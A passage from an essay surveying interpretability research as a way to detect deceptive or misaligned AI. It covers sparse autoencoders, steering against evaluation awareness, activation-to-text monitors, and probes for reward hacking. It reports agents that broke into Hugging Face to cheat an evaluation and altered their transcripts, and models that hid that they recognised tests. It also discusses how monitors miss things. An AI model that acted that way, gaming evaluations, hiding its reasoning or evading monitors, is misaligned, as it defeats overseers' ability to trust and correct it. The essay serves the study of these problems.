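Without the suppression, the summaries would have been plausible but untested. But in the invented example, suppressing the dates alone would also correct the answer, so a successful repair doesn't show that the verses were needed for the mistake. It also doesn't explain how the model compares decimals when it gets them right.

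Yudkowsky writes that he "started applauding, hard". He had never seen anyone directly debug a language model's thought, though he says somebody may have done it earlier. He adds that the repair would have been trivial in a five-line program, and that knowing something related to millions of activations isn't the same as knowing everything about one of them.

Transluce's researchers got further than the unexplained pattern in layer 47 that he had predicted in 2021, since they traced a mistake to a cause and removed it. But they already knew that 9.9 was bigger than 9.11. They suppressed the model's reading of the numbers as Bible verses, which is the right reading when someone asks which of two verses comes later. They could tell which activations to suppress only because they knew what the question meant.

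### Amodei's race

In April 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of Open Philanthropy's advisors in 2016, published a much more hopeful assessment, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He bets strongly that within five to ten years an "MRI for AI" will reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced systems. He worries that this may be too slow, because AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he considers it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. He agrees with MIRI that opacity is dangerous, but he believes that people can only steer the technology and cannot stop it. He wants more researchers, rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, and export controls on chips, which he thinks might give democracies a year or two to spend on interpretability.

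His optimism came largely from progress on a problem called superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units. Suppose dogs raise the first unit by 1, boats raise the second by 1, and jazz raises both by 1. If both units read 1, the text could be about jazz, or about dogs and boats. Researchers deal with this by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs the readings from as few concepts as possible. Here it would identify jazz. That is usually a good guess, since most text involves only a few of the concepts a model represents, but it is wrong for a story about a dog on a boat.

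Anthropic used this method to find over 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, including "genres of music that express discontent". Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more, so the 30 million would be 3% at most. If they were a random sample, any particular concept would have a 3% chance of being included. If a dangerous habit involved five concepts, and seeing any one of them would make an auditor suspicious, the auditor would have about a 14% chance of becoming suspicious.

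Researchers had also begun to trace how one concept leads to another. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model's "Dallas" concept activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". In a larger version of Olah's auditing game, one team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools, though they had the advantage of knowing that the model had a fault.

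Amodei imagines developers working like doctors, who scan a patient, prescribe a drug and scan again. The comparison is imperfect because a network may only have learned to hide the fault if developers retrain it until its scan looks clean. Tumours don't adapt to scanners in this way.

Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

### Proving that nothing is there

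A month later Nanda, writing in a personal capacity, criticised an argument he had once believed, that a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes, so people have to look inside to find out whether it is aligned. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), he accepts that behaviour is poor evidence, but objects that people don't hold interpretability to the same standard. The tools miss things, and it is hard to measure progress when nobody has the right answers to compare with. He also finds it incredibly hard to prove a negative, because auditors who find no sign of deception may have missed it.

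The bank's mortgage network shows why ruling out faults is much harder than finding one. An auditor can show that the network treats people from poor districts worse by finding the −2 in its second unit, but to show that it contains no unfairness of any kind, the auditor has to check every number in both units. Finding a problem may therefore take only a small fraction of the understanding that Deep Blue's engineers had, while ruling problems out may take nearly all of it.

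One commenter suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a network could get around this by running only that part and leaving out the remaining 0.1%, where the deception might be. Olah's colleague Gabriel Goh had proposed a similar standard in 2019, that a readable version of a network should be able to replace the original. Another commenter answered that the best explanations so far covered only tiny parts of a model and captured perhaps 20–50% of those parts. Another reply warned that a reconstruction can include things nobody has understood, because the concepts in it may not mean quite what their labels suggest.

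Nanda concluded that no current line of research would produce highly reliable ways to check a superintelligence, whether by looking inside it or only by watching what it does. He made an exception for possible discoveries by large numbers of AI researchers, which he felt unable to predict. He still wanted people to invest in interpretability as one of several defences. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning misses 20% of dangerous cases, and one that reads its activations misses 50%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 10% of cases get past both. If the second monitor also misses everything the first one misses, 20% still get past both.

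By December 2025 his team had changed its work to match. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that the team could tackle directly and test. In a talk published the same day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda used the example of evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. When Anthropic studied this in Claude Sonnet, simple steering worked better than complex methods. Steering means adding a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations, and researchers can do it without knowing how the model recognises a test. If two activations average (3, 1) during tests and (1, 1) otherwise, researchers can subtract the difference, (2, 0), and see whether the model behaves differently when it no longer registers the test.

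### Reading what a model doesn't write

Anthropic's researchers used a newer tool to look for the same thing before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool, which consists of two copies of a language model trained together. One turns a list of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the list from the description alone. Suppose the original activations are (4, 2), and the second copy rebuilds (4, 0) from the description "the user is probably a nurse". The squared error is 4. If adding "and this looks like a test" lets it rebuild (4, 2), the error falls to zero, so training favours the fuller description.

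The tool revealed cases in which Claude believed that it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Good behaviour in a test is less reassuring if the model knows it is a test. AI auditors also did better with the tool than with the alternatives at finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. But the tool's training rewards only accurate reconstruction, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explicitly encourage faithful or even understandable descriptions. They therefore checked their findings with other methods.

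A probe, which takes fewer resources, is a simple formula that adds up activations, each multiplied by a fixed number, and raises an alarm if the total is high enough. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal when a model games its grading, and probes that detect it. Even a very good probe needs a second check. Suppose a model cheats on one task in a thousand, and a probe catches 99% of the cheating and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest tasks. In a million tasks, it would catch 990 of the 1,000 cheats and wrongly flag 9,990 honest runs, so only about 9% of its alarms would be real.

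That July, hundreds of OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. Investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written, some of which the agents had altered. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, found that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" never appear in the 91-page report by METR, an independent evaluator. METR had no access to the main model, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers had none either. The incident therefore doesn't show whether interpretability tools would have worked.

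MIRI's leaders have concentrated on the danger it revealed. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, their review of the year since the book, how agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. Soares had argued in 2015 that a search can find strategies its makers never considered. He had to use an evolved circuit as his example then, but by 2026 he could cite large numbers of AI agents that had worked together to cheat.

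Anthropic uses interpretability to investigate its own incidents, and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason for a change of direction at the company. For years its interpretability team mainly aimed to understand networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey also says that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

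A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text has gone well enough for Anthropic to build monitors on it and run them in production. Lindsey wrote on December 3, 2026, less than a month before Amodei's 2027 target, that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Amodei's forecast of five to ten years could still come true, but two of the leading teams have decided that full explanation isn't the best use of their time. That fits Yudkowsky and Soares's doubts about the pace. It doesn't show that full explanation is out of reach, because a team with urgent problems may postpone a goal it still thinks is achievable.

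### Are the networks already clean?

Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, helped pioneer the study of single units at OpenAI. He was long pessimistic about understanding networks in detail but has become more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. The most famous example was a unit in InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it was responding to a V shape that they share. He argues that people can already understand most single units in models with up to trillions of parameters.

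Cammarata's most interesting result is that design changes made 99–100% of the units in InceptionV1's last layer easy to interpret, where researchers had previously found almost none they could interpret. Other people had introduced these changes to help deep networks learn, not to make them transparent, and the model's size and training data stayed the same. In 2018 MIRI went looking for a replacement for gradient descent because it wanted transparent systems. If Cammarata is right, ordinary changes to a network's structure can provide some of that transparency without replacing gradient descent.

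Goodfire has other evidence for this view. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that Goodfire's researchers removed the weakest 92% of unit activations in a language model, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Someone explaining a typical answer can therefore ignore most of the network. But average error is a poor measure of rare behaviour. If a model did something dangerous on one text in a million, removing the units responsible would hardly change its average error.

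Single units are already useful for safety work on models that anyone can download. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single units generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. The units also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Testing only the model's answers could easily miss this.

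Other researchers are unconvinced by Cammarata's essay. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. His figure isn't directly comparable with Yudkowsky and Soares's range, although it is lower than their most pessimistic estimate, because he was estimating how much of a model people understand and they were estimating how much of the necessary progress the field has made. Hilton and Cammarata could both be roughly right if people can say what most units respond to but can't explain how billions of them produce a decision.

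### What a theory of agents would add

None of these tools depends on a theorem about ideal agents. Amodei says sparse autoencoders came from signal processing, and probes, steering and text translators are machine learning techniques. Anthropic also found a part of Claude's processing that holds thoughts missing from its output, and calls it a "global workspace", a term from cognitive science.

The closest connection is to the informal theory of learned optimisers. In 2019 Hubinger and his colleagues argued that a deceptive system would behave well until it expected training to stop changing it. Hubinger later moved to Anthropic and co-authored the paper on turning activations into text. The 2019 argument explains why auditors should care about a model's unspoken belief that it is being tested, but they could also have thought of looking for such a belief just by noticing that models often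 recognise tests.

People might overcome many of the limits with better tools, more computing power and more researchers, all of which a billion dollars could buy. Theory wouldn't help with these limits, because a definition of an agent won't identify the remaining 970 million concepts or correct a mistranslated activation.

Theory could help more with Nanda's problem of proving a negative. Without a general account of deception, auditors can look only for the forms they have thought of. Suppose someone proved that any system that can reliably deceive its overseers must keep an estimate of whether they are watching. Auditors could then search for that estimate, and not finding it would be evidence that the system could not reliably deceive them. The proof would have to apply to trained networks and not just to ideal reasoners, and auditors would still need a tool that could find any such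 estimate.

Researchers could also use a theory to test their tools. They can check a date detector because they know which texts contain dates, but to check a goal detector they need networks whose goals they already know. They now plant faults in a model and see whether auditors find them. But a planted habit of exploiting loopholes may look quite different inside the network from a goal that develops during ordinary training. Without a good account of what a goal is, researchers can't easily tell whether a tool that finds the planted habit would also find the goal.

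Yudkowsky and Soares write that understanding what AIs are thinking would be "enormously helpful" for alignment research but not a full solution. Their reason, which Yudkowsky had already given in *AGI Ruin*, is that reading a system's thoughts doesn't automatically let anyone shape them. They don't name agent theory as the rest of the solution. But developers who suppressed the activations behind a hidden plan, as Transluce suppressed those related to dates and Bible verses, would still have to decide what the model should pursue instead.
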